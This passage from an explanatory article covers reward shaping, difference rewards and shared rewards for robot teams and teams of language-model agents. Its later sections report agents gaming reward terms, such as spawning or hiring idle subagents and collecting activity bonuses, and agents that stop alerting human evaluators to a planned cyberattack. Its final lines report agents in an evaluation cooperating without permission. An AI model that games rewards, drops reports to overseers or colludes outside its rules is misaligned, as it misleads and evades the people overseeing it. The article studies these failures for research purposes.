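But the agents that collected so much reward hardly reached any goals. A team of 16 reached about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. Abboud and Gal found that the agents stepped back and forth to collect the waypoint reward on every other step. ARMS had made the agents better at earning the original reward, which contained this re-entry loop. A network that reproduced the original ranking perfectly would have preserved the loop too.

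More exploration reduced the problem. Abboud and Gal raised the coefficient that encourages random actions from 0.023 to 0.35, and the team of 16 then reached about 8 goals per episode. A team of 32 went from about 3 goals to 30. With MAPPO, a team of eight still reached only about one. Goal counts are available only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether agents with simpler rewards reached more or fewer goals. On 50 new maps, teams of 32 trained with more exploration averaged 4.3 collisions per step under ARMS, 6.6 under potential-based shaping and 7.8 without shaping. The lower rate under ARMS suggests better coordination, although agents that move less also collide less.

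### Separate policies for helper rewards

Another way to protect the true objective is to keep the helper reward out of it. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) give every agent several policies. One learns from the true reward, and each of the others learns from one helper reward, which they call an assistance reward. At every step, a controller uses the agent's observation to pick the policy that chooses the action. The controller learns only from the true reward, so it is rewarded for picking a helper policy only when doing so leads to true reward. All the policies learn from the shared experience, with a correction for actions that another policy chose.

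The test was a StarCraft battle with three soldiers on the team. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the assistance reward counted only damage to the enemy. The assistance reward was misleading because it did not reward the soldiers for staying alive.

| Training reward | Result |
|---|---|
| True reward only | Too sparse to learn a good policy |
| Damage only | Wins about half the time |
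| Damage and true reward added together | Wins about half the time |
| Separate policies with a controller | Wins almost always |

The method worked with both MAPPO and QMIX. IRAT, an earlier method that also trains two policies per agent but limits how far they can differ, won almost every battle too. The comparison covers only one small battle scenario. Each additional helper reward also requires training another policy. Yang and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy when the agents use tables, but the proof gives less assurance when they use neural networks.

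Unlike potential-based shaping, this approach lets a designer use a crude helper reward without rewriting it as a potential. But it has the same limit. If the fleet's true reward has an arrival bonus of 1, the controller learns to pick policies that strand the third robot.

### Fading the shaping out

A simpler option is to multiply the helper reward by a weight w and reduce w to zero during training, so the agents finish training on the true reward alone. Designers usually do this with helper rewards that are not potential-based, since a correct potential-based reward doesn't change the best policies at any weight.

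Under the closeness reward described at the beginning, hovering beside the destination earns 0.9w per step and loses 0.1 to the step penalty, so it remains the best plan until w falls below about 0.11. If w falls steadily from 1 to 0, the reward favours hovering for almost 90% of the fading period. It favours going in promptly only in the last part of training, and by then the robot's policy may have become so fixed that it rarely tries anything else.

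Fading out the helper reward ensures that the final phase of training has the right objective, but a team may stay with whatever it learned before. If the helper has led the agents to an equilibrium that also exists under the true reward, such as always playing safe in the penalty game, removing it gives no individual agent a reason to change.

An abrupt switch from the shaped reward to the true reward can also undo what agents have learned. Yang and colleagues trained some teams on damage rewards first, then switched them to the true reward halfway through. They report that the switch can destabilise learning, especially for methods that rely on value estimates. After the switch, a critic that has learned to predict damage rewards is wrong about almost every state. Changing the reward gradually gives the critic time to adjust.

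Potential-based shaping can lose its guarantee if the weight changes during an episode. The correct reward is γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s), which applies the new weight to the potential of the new state. If the designer instead multiplies all of F by the current weight, the sum no longer telescopes. Each visit to a state then adds a reward of (wₖ₋₁ − wₖ)Φ(s), before discounting, which is another small closeness reward. It is negligible when w falls over millions of steps. If w fell evenly from 1 to 0 over a 50-step episode, it would be 2% of the potential at every step. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids the problem.

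Methods that store and reuse old experience should also recalculate the potentials of both the departure and arrival states with the same current potential function, as Bahrpeyma describes. If the program updates only the arrival state's potential, the terms no longer cancel.

The weights can depend on match results instead of a fixed timetable. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used this approach for simulated football players in teams of two. The players received rewards for scoring, penalties for conceding, and two shaping rewards, one for moving towards the ball and one for sending the ball towards the opponents' goal. A population of 32 agents trained together. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it could inherit the stronger agent's network and reward weights, with random changes to the reward weights.

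The shaping rewards helped the agents start winning early against opponents that moved at random. The relative weight of the reward for moving towards the ball then fell quickly, although nobody had scheduled the decrease. This reward counted movement towards the ball but ignored movement away from it, as in the bicycle example, so keeping its weight high permanently could have rewarded running in circles. The players crowded around the ball at first and later spread out. Liu and colleagues tested passing by placing two opponents in front of a player with the ball and a teammate to one side. They ran 100 episodes with the teammate on each side. An agent from early in training made 0 passes to one side and 31 to the other, and much later in training the same agent made 76 and 56.

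This method needs a measure of success that the designers trust, such as winning a match. For the robots, that measure could be the share of episodes in which all three arrive. Selecting policies by the fleet's total reward with B = 1 would favour stranding, no matter how the shaping weights changed.

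## Dividing credit among agents

Individual rewards put the two robots in front in conflict with the third, because they get more reward for rushing through the passage than for taking turns. A team reward removes that conflict if the arrival bonus is large enough. But a robot that gets the same reward regardless of its contribution may learn to do very little.

### The lazy agent

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent does the work and the other stays idle. Their example is a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots usually turn out worse, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. They also saw the problem when a single learner controlled two agents, because the idle agent's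 experiments got in the working agent's way.

Agents that learn separately from a team reward can also misattribute it. Each sees only part of the map, so a reward for something its partner did out of sight looks like the result of its own last action.

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), one of the methods that failed in the key and laser tasks, are Sunehag and colleagues' remedy. VDN learns a separate value for each agent and trains the sum to predict the team's return:

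Q(team) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here hᵢ is everything agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. The training data don't show which agent earned a reward. But Q₁ depends only on the first agent's observations, so it mostly learns the rewards that those observations help predict. In a maze task called Fetch, the team earned a reward of 3 for picking up an item and 5 for bringing it back, and each agent's value rose just before that agent brought an item back.

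The VDN versions did much better than separate learners and the ordinary centralised learner across seven maze tasks with ten runs each. However, VDN with a separate network for each agent produced a lazy agent in Fetch when the maze had a single narrow corridor. Giving both agents the same network and a label for each one's role solved that task. Sharing a network caused problems in another task, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

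A sum of per-agent values also can't represent an action that is good only if the partner matches it. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the two best outcomes each give a reward of 10, and the two outcomes in which one agent aims for the first and the other for the second each give k. If every reward were the sum of one term per agent, both pairs of outcomes would have the same total, but the totals are 20 and 2k.

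### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer had proposed a more direct solution in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). It gives each agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

G is the team's score, z is what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i. Researchers now call Dᵢ the difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer called it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film.

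In the passage example with B = 10, suppose robot A is one of the two robots in front. Without it, the other two would take turns and both arrive at step 20, for a total of 2 × (10 − 2) = 16. Robot A's rewards are then:

| Robot A's choice | Individual reward | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 7 | 21 | 21 − 16 = 5 |
| Rush | 9 | 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |

Under the difference reward, rushing lowers A's reward by 8 and the fleet's score by 8. These match because the 16 doesn't depend on what A does. Any change in A's behaviour that raises its difference reward therefore raises the team's score by the same amount.

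The subtraction removes noise that a team reward leaves in. Suppose the fleet also includes 20 robots in another building, whose total varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 40. With a team reward, A would need to try each choice in about 200 episodes before the difference of 8 was twice its standard error. The difference reward cancels the other building's total, which is the same with or without A.

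A difference reward helps when an agent can't see its own effect on the team's reward, but it doesn't help a weaker footballer learn to shoot. If the team scores less when that player shoots, the player's difference reward for shooting is lower by the same amount. The player still needs a reason to practise, such as an individual bonus.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* proves that the pure Nash equilibria (those in which no agent randomises) are the same under difference rewards as under the team reward. Bad equilibria therefore remain, including safe play in the penalty game.

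Difference rewards also don't add up to the team's score. If all three robots take turns and each receives 5, the rewards sum to 15, but the fleet earned 21. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint result, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. If a robot alone would earn 9, robot A contributes 9 when it joins first, 7 when it joins second and 5 when it joins last. The average is 7, and three times 7 is 21. The difference reward is only the last of those contributions, so it takes much less computation.

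### If the total favours stranding

Any flaw in the team's score carries over to the difference reward. With B = 1, the fleet totals −6 when the robots take turns and −5 when rushing strands the third robot. Without A, the other two would total −2, so A's difference reward is −4 for taking turns and −3 for rushing.

The third robot's incentive changes too. Its individual reward is −2 if it gets through and −5 if it doesn't, so it earns more by getting through. If the other two would again total −2 without it, its difference reward is −4 for getting through and −3 for staying at the entrance. It now earns more by staying, even though the credit is divided correctly.

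Wolpert and Tumer point out that an agent can raise both its own reward and the total while reducing other agents' rewards by any amount. The remedy is to change the score before dividing it among the agents. If G is the lowest return in the fleet instead of the sum, A's difference reward with B = 1 is −1 for taking turns and −4 for rushing.

### Where the counterfactual comes from

The score without the agent is a counterfactual, a score for something that didn't happen. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) describes two usual choices: remove the agent altogether, or replace its state and action with a default. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant that compares the agent's action with its average action. In some problems a designer can calculate the counterfactual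 exactly, but in others, as *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes, the designer must estimate it.

The shortcut of deleting an agent from the record of an episode fails in the passage example because it gives A its individual reward, which again favors rushing. If everyone took turns, the other two robots' recorded returns add up to 14, so A receives 21 − 14 = 7. If A rushed, the other two have recorded returns of 9 and −5, so A receives 13 − 4 = 9. The third robot's recorded return still reflects being stuck behind A, even after A is deleted.

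Wolpert and Tumer's guarantee requires resetting everything the agent's action can affect, not only the agent. They set all of it to fixed values, which needs no model of how the episode would have gone. But robot A can affect when every other robot gets through the passage. Resetting all of that subtracts a term that A's action can't change from the fleet's total, so A still receives a team reward within the passage. The only noise this removes is from the other building.

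Running a simulation again without A gives the 16 used above but takes extra computation. In a one-step game with K agents, *Look Back* (2026) counts 1 + K reward evaluations per episode for difference rewards and 1 + 20K for COMA, which tries every alternative action. With 60 agents, that is 61 and 1,201. The paper's own method compares each agent's action with three alternatives, which takes 1 + 3K evaluations. Given 10 million evaluations, this method beat difference rewards with 8 and 20 agents and did about as well with 60. A version that generated the alternatives from a learned model of the environment got the highest return for a given amount of real experience.

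COMA usually avoids the simulator by asking a critic. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its formula as

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, weighted by how likely its policy πᵢ is to choose them, and the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ stay fixed. If robot A currently takes turns 25% of the time, its baseline is 0.25 × 21 + 0.75 × 13 = 15. Taking turns then scores +6 and rushing −2, which is again a difference of 8.

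These figures assume a critic that accurately estimates the value of actions the robot rarely takes. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) avoid that requirement in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* by differencing the reward function itself. When the function is unknown, they train a network to predict the reward.

Whatever the method, an error in the estimate matters only if it varies with the agent's own choice. If the estimate is 20 instead of 16 in both cases, A receives 1 for taking turns and −7 for rushing, so taking turns is still better by 8. But if the estimate is 16 after taking turns and less than 8 after rushing, rushing looks better.

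### Adding a potential

Difference rewards tell an agent how much it contributed, and potential-based shaping can tell it where to go. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two in two ways:

- Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) keeps the team reward and uses the counterfactual score as the potential, Φ(s) = G(s₋ᵢ). The designer needs no knowledge of the task beyond that score.
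- Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP) gives each agent its difference reward plus potential-based shaping, with a potential the designer writes by hand.

CaP keeps the Nash equilibria of the team reward, and DRiP keeps those of the difference reward, so neither combination can fix a total reward that is higher when agents are left stranded.

In one test problem, a hundred agents choose among five sections of a beach, and a section with x agents scores x · e^(−x/7), which is highest at seven agents. The best total, about 10.3, comes from putting seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. Spreading the agents evenly scores only 5.7.

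With individual rewards, each agent receives the score of its own section, so one of the 72 agents in the crowded beach section could raise its reward from about 0.002 to 2.55 by moving to a section with seven agents. With difference rewards, the same agent receives −0.0003 if it stays and −0.024 if it moves, so it stays. This is the intended result, although it leaves all 72 agents in a section that is worth almost nothing to them.

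In 30 runs of a one-step version of the problem, individual rewards did poorly, the team reward did better, and difference rewards did better still. DRiP reached the highest score and converged 23.8 times as fast as difference rewards alone. But its hand-written potential assigned each agent to a section, with seven on each of four sections and 72 on the fifth, so it already contained most of the solution. CaP, which used no hand-written potential, beat the plain team reward but not the team reward with the hand-written potential.

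*Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) later similarly based a potential on what would happen if an agent were absent from the current step onwards.

### Robots that can measure only time

A small physical robot often can't observe the team's score, let alone what the score would be without that robot. *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* (Kaminka and Douchan, 2025) derives a difference reward for robots that search for items, carry them home and keep running into each other. Each robot knows only how long it spent avoiding a collision (A) and how long it then worked undisturbed (P).

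An earlier method had each robot minimise A/(A + P), the share of its own time that it lost. This can hurt the swarm. Suppose a robot trying to enter the home area loses 2 of every 10 seconds if it pushes forward and 4 if it backs off. It pushes, because its share is then 0.2 rather than 0.4. If pushing also makes three nearby robots lose 2 seconds each, the swarm loses 8 seconds instead of the 4 it would lose if the robot backed off.

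Kaminka and Douchan add the others' losses to the index:

(A + nA₀) / (A + P)

The number of nearby robots is n, and A₀ is a guess at the time each one loses. In the example, pushing now scores 0.8 and backing off scores 0.4, where lower is better. The total time lost to avoidance provably determines how much the swarm collects, under assumptions that include every robot taking part in every collision.

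In practice a robot can't measure A₀, so it estimates it from its own experience. The options include zero (which brings back the selfish index), its own avoidance time in this collision, and the lowest average time among its avoidance methods. The last estimate is the same whichever method the robot picks, so it doesn't reflect that pushing is worse for the others than backing off, and it rewards only a longer gap before the next collision.

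The results are mixed. In a warehouse simulator, robots chose to evade for either 20 or 2,000 milliseconds. With ordinary Q-learning, the selfish index beat every version that counted the others' losses. With a variant of Q-learning that gives more weight to longer intervals, the lowest-average guess did best.

Kaminka and Douchan also ran hour-long tabletop trials with real robots 6.5 centimetres wide. Teams of four did best when every robot used the short evasion. The best teams of eight mixed short and long evasions, and the selfish index was enough to produce such a mixture. These results support letting robots develop different habits on crowded ground more strongly than they support the corrected reward.

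### Mixing individual and team rewards

A mixture needs no counterfactual. Each agent receives

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward,

with a weight τ between 0 and 1. The best-known example is OpenAI Five, the team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. OpenAI called the weight "team spirit" and raised it during training, so that agents first got clear feedback on their own play and later learned to put the team first.

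In the passage with B = 10, a robot in front prefers taking turns once τ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A schedule that starts τ below this threshold rewards rushing at first, and the robots have to unlearn it later. With B = 1, no weight τ makes the robot prefer taking turns, because rushing is better both for the robot itself and for the fleet's average.

Another kind of mixture shares rewards fully, but only within small groups. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, trained six agents with PPO in Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Each team member received the team's average reward.

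| Teams | Typical division of labour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents on their own | One cleans, five wait for apples | Low |
| One team of six | Four clean, two pick | High |
| Two teams of three, or three teams of two | Two clean, four pick | Highest |

The single team had the right objective but still put too many agents on cleaning. Radke and colleagues conclude that smaller teams make it easier to learn useful roles. A likely reason is that credit assignment is easier when an agent shares rewards with one or two others instead of five, because the apples it collects make up a larger part of the reward it receives.

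The advantage held on average over eight training runs, but only for teams of equal size in this one game. Three teams of two also shared the apples less equally than two teams of three. With two cleaners and four pickers, one of the three pairs can pick apples while the other two pairs do the cleaning.

Radke and colleagues also tested 30 agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. They calculate that an agent benefits from cooperating if its chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). With c = 1, this threshold is 67% for b = 2 and 33% for b = 5. With five teams of six, the chance is only 20%, so both cases should favour defection. Agents cooperated only with teammates at b = 2, but learned to cooperate with everyone at b = 5.

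The formula doesn't explain that result because it assumes that an agent doesn't know whether it is facing a teammate. The trained agents could see their partner's team, so they could have cooperated only with teammates. In the experiments, partial sharing kept cooperation going when the benefit of cooperating was at least five times its cost. When the benefit was only twice the cost, cooperation didn't reliably extend beyond the team.

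### Payments between agents

Agents can also keep their own rewards and give each other bonuses or penalties. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that such schemes often depend on the size of these incentives. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, needs a token worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If every reward triples, the token must be worth at least 3.

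DRIVE has agents exchange differences in reward. An agent that has done at least as well as its critic predicted sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. For example, if a lone defector earns 0 and its victim has averaged −3, the victim sends back −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0. This removes the incentive to defect. The correction also scales with the rewards, so if every reward triples, the correction triples too.

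Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in this game, in two versions of a coin-collecting game and in Harvest with 12 agents, with 20 runs each. With constant rewards, agents trained with either DRIVE or MATE cooperated well, and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest. When the rewards grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated during training, DRIVE maintained cooperation, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. MATE coped only with steady growth in Harvest.

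DRIVE's guarantee holds only if the rewards of all agents change by the same factor and offset at the same time. For games longer than one move, training must also normalise the returns. Agents must also report honestly, since a false reply can impose an undeserved fine.

DRIVE would give the two robots in front a reason to take turns in the passage, even though the fleet's total reward before the exchange is higher when they strand the third. Neither a difference reward nor team spirit can do this. If each plan is treated as a single move and B = 1, rushing gives the three robots 0, 0 and −5, which the exchange changes to −5, −5 and 0. Taking turns leaves all three at −2, so the robots in front do better by taking turns. But the third robot now earns more by being left behind than by arriving, so it could stop at the entrance on purpose to collect the compensation.

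## Shared rewards for teams of language-model agents

A language model can act as an agent by writing text that calls tools, such as a search engine or a file editor. Developers increasingly run several copies of one model on the same problem. Like the designers of a robot fleet, they must decide whether to reward each copy or the whole team, whether to penalize the time taken, and whether to add bonuses for steps that look useful.

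Many of these systems train without a critic, using GRPO or a similar method. The developer runs several attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards:

A = (R − R̄) / σ

Here R is the reward for one attempt, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The simplest extension to teams gives the same A to every token from every agent. If two of eight teams earn 0.9 and the other six earn 0, A is about 1.7 for every token from the two successful teams and −0.6 for every token from the rest.

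### A reward for the best answer

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, used this approach to train teams with no leader, assigned roles or turn order. Each agent decides when to work alone, when to send a message and when to read one. The team reward in their method, s³, is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used),

where S is 1 if at least one agent gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875, one that succeeds with all of it earns 0.75, and one that fails earns 0.

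Jha and colleagues penalize token use only in successful teams because a failing team could otherwise raise its reward by quitting early, like a robot that crashes to escape step penalties. If failing teams faced the same penalty, a team that used its full allowance and succeeded with probability q would average a reward of q − 0.25. Quitting at once would be better at any success rate below 25%, and in one of the paper's tasks teams began at about 3%. At that rate, all eight attempts at a problem fail 78% of the time. The rewards for those eight attempts would differ only in the token penalty, and dividing by σ would turn even tiny differences into full-sized updates towards quitting.

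The penalty can still favour a hasty team that fails more often. Suppose a team succeeds 90% of the time when it uses its full allowance and 70% of the time when it uses a tenth of it. Its average reward is 0.675 with the full allowance and 0.683 with a tenth.

The reward counts the team's best answer because a sum would give larger teams more reward simply for their size. An average would reward each agent for being right itself, which Jha and colleagues expect would lead agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. They did not test a sum, an average or a penalty for failures, so they support these choices with reasoning rather than experiments.

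Rewarding only the best result suits these tasks because the user needs only one correct answer. It would be a poor choice for the robots in the passage, because the fleet would earn its full reward once the first robot arrived.

### Sorting numbers and searching rooms

In the first of two tasks, each of four agents receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four in order. In the second, the agents search separate copies of the same branching maze for the exit, which is one of 27 end rooms, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent reaches it. The models were small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on new problems after training.

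| Training | Sorting numbers | Finding the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward with messages | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual rewards with messages | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Team reward without messages | not tested | 70.3% |
| Trained alone, best of four | not tested | 80.2% |
| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% | not tested |

Individual rewards failed in the sorting task because sending a number helps only the other agents. Late in training, agents that never sent their number gave the right list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent theirs, but their silence lowered the team's chance of success. Agents did not have to reason about this incentive to stay silent. Silent agents mentioned reward or credit in their reasoning in only 1% of turns, and they often planned to send their number. Many read a teammate's message first and then never sent their own.

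Under the team reward, about 80% of teams ended up with every agent broadcasting its number exactly once. These agents started from the base model, so they learned the routine during training, although the prompt contained an example broadcast. The policy still worked with eight agents, succeeding more than 20 times as often as the imitation method, but every method performed poorly with 16 agents.

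In the maze, individual rewards did as well as the team reward. A report of a dead end helps any agent that reads it, and every agent could find the exit alone. Under individual rewards only the winner earned anything, so an agent could in principle have gained by misleading the others, but both kinds of team had started by imitating scripted explorers that shared their findings. Imitation brought success to 84.9%, and reinforcement learning then added 4.7 points. Teams trained without the demonstrations reached only 13.5%.

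Messages helped the agents divide the search. Every agent saw the doors in the same order, so teams without messages tended to crowd into the first branch and did much worse when the exit lay behind the third door. After correction for multiple comparisons, the lead over agents trained alone was statistically significant with six agents (7.3 points) but not with four. Each condition had only one training run, so another run could give different results.

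### One reward for a whole organisation

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) applied the same undivided credit to a 120-billion-parameter model trained in 147 environments. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The agents share files and a message board. Every token from every agent receives the same A, with no estimate of each agent's contribution.

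Here the team reward is the sum of the agents' rewards. This may favour larger teams, especially when several agents can each score for the same answer. But in many of these environments, rewards measure joint progress, such as trading profits or the share of software tests that pass, so adding an agent raises the total only if it contributes to that progress.

A separate term does favour larger teams, by penalising the organisation for each specialist it could have hired but didn't. Zarov and colleagues included it because they wanted the model to practise working in a group. As with the handoff bonus in Overcooked, the agents could satisfy this term without doing anything useful, by hiring specialists and leaving them idle.

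The reward includes no time penalty. Instead, a deadline ends each attempt, at two hours early in training and just over five hours by the end. Working in parallel helps if it brings in more reward before the deadline, but finishing early with the same result earns nothing extra. A failing organisation therefore gains nothing by quitting. Where rewards can be negative, though, doing nothing earns 0, which is better than a negative reward. Zarov and colleagues dealt with this in several environments by excluding attempts that earned exactly zero from training, so that training would not favour inaction over a failed attempt.

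Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, an organisation with up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Much of that gain came from generating more text. The table compares the organisation with one agent, one agent made to produce as many tokens as the organisation, and eight separate agents with another copy selecting their best answer.

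| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Web research | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

Across the benchmarks where the organisation beat a single agent, letting the single agent work longer produced about four fifths of the same gain. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the time.

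These results show that a large model can improve at team tasks without individual credit. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a version with individual credit, so the results don't establish whether undivided credit is the best choice. They also didn't train a single agent with the same computing power on the same environments. Their method used large batches, up to 900 groups of 16 attempts each, to average out the noise from rewarding every token alike. They doubt that large batches alone would be enough for hundreds of agents.

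A team reward also leaves out whatever the designer did not think to include. In one simulation, the agents refused throughout training to take part in a planned cyberattack, but the share of runs in which any of them alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by the end. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

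### A partner that stops contributing

Giving every agent the same reward can also leave one idle, like the weaker footballer who learns not to shoot. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, where two agents take turns on mathematics problems. One plans and the other carries out the steps, and both are rewarded based on whether the final answer is right. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or copied the plan.

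Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by hiding one of its steps from the model and checking how much the prediction of the next step changed. The second agent's influence rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. On one benchmark, the trained pair scored 74.4%, slightly below its score of 75.0% before training. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6% but did not restore the second agent's influence.

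Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If one attempt reaches the right answer in two turns and another takes six, each turn in the shorter attempt gets an update three times as large, provided the turns are otherwise alike. Attempts with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter early in training, so when they succeeded, they received more reinforcement per turn.

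The formula's bias towards brevity comes from successful attempts. The paper argues that the formula also favours short attempts when they fail, but the division actually strengthens the push away from each turn of a short failure. The s³ method divides each team's update by its number of tokens, which gives short successes a similar advantage. In its sorting task, a team with a silent agent could hardly succeed, so this advantage led to concise messages rather than silence.

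To address this, Zhang and colleagues removed the division by the number of turns. They also added credit for a step's influence on the next one. To reduce the effect of wording, they averaged this influence over similar steps in other attempts. Finally, they let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns +1 if hiding the discarded work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse.

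| Average over seven benchmarks | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent trained with GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| ReMA with the remedy | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Without the remedy, two trained agents did worse than one. Removing any one of the three parts lowered the scores on all four benchmarks. Some benchmarks are small, and on one of them a drop from 20.0% to 13.3% is a difference of only two questions. On a larger set of olympiad problems, the score fell from 52.3% to 47.9% with the division by turns left in, and to 45.3% without the credit for influence.

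Influence is a proxy for contribution, since a misleading step can change what the partner writes next as much as a helpful one. The method also rewards a correct final answer, which limits how much reward an agent can gain from steps that are influential but wrong. A difference reward would measure an agent's effect on the answer directly, but estimating it would require many more attempts.

### Bonuses for parallel work

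The Chinese developer Moonshot AI avoided dividing credit among agents in its Kimi K2.5 model by training only one of them, the orchestrator. The orchestrator splits a task into parts and starts subagents to work on them. The subagents are earlier versions of the model with fixed weights. The reason, according to *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), is that whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show how well each subagent did.

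The orchestrator's reward is

λ₁ × parallel bonus + λ₂ × finish bonus + task reward,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Each bonus addresses a particular failure:

- The parallel bonus rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. Without it, training can settle on doing everything with one agent, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse.
- The finish bonus rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. It counters an exploit of the first bonus, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task in a meaningful way.

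The second bonus fixes the problem with the first, but an orchestrator could still collect both by handing out ten trivial subtasks and having them all completed, without getting closer to an answer. The Kimi Team therefore reduces the weights of both bonuses to zero during training, so that only the task reward remains. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as encouraging parallel work first and shifting towards task success later. The orchestrator could still keep a habit it learned while the bonuses lasted, as with any helper reward that fades out.

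A limit on time gives the orchestrator a lasting reason to work in parallel. The Kimi Team measures time in critical steps, which at each stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and four subagents take 10, 10, 10 and 30, the stage counts as 31. Dividing the subagents' 60 steps evenly reduces the count to 16. Like the makespan of a robot fleet, this measure depends on the last agent to finish, so an extra subagent helps only if it shortens the longest branch. But the measure doesn't penalize waste, since a hundred subagents that each take 15 steps would also count as 16.

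With subagents, the model's score on a test of broad web searches rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and it ran up to 4.5 times as fast. Parallel work and accuracy increased together during training. The Kimi Team does not report results with either bonus removed, so the effect of each is unknown. A 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, also finds too little published detail to reproduce the method. It describes the first bonus as a reward for real speed gains, but *Kimi K2.5* describes it as a reward for starting subagents, which is much easier to exploit.

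### Rewarding activity in a single agent

A bonus for activity can mislead a single agent too. Suppose a coding agent earns 0.1 for opening the right file, 0.1 for running the tests and 1 for a working repair. If it can't yet repair anything, it can still earn up to 0.2 from the first two steps. When the developer compares a group of failed attempts, the ones that earned the most from these steps get a positive advantage A. Training then makes the agent take these steps more often without fixing more bugs.

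*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an account of training runs on small budgets, reports a similar gap between reward and results. In one case, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another set of runs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on bugs in whole software repositories. Training eventually became stable, but the model did not learn to fix the bugs. When reward is above zero and the success rate stays flat, Verma first checks whether the model can reach a solution at all.

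Verma recommends partial credit when a model succeeds so rarely that its reward stays at zero. If the model then exploits the extra reward terms, the next step is to make them depend on a correct answer. Conditional terms, like the bonus for using search tools, can't help a model that never succeeds. For the repository bugs, Verma instead had the model learn from a stronger one.

### Giving up a score for the group

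In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately in an OpenAI evaluation began to cooperate without permission. Some gave up their own scores to obtain information that could help the others. This is puzzling if training taught each agent to raise its own score.

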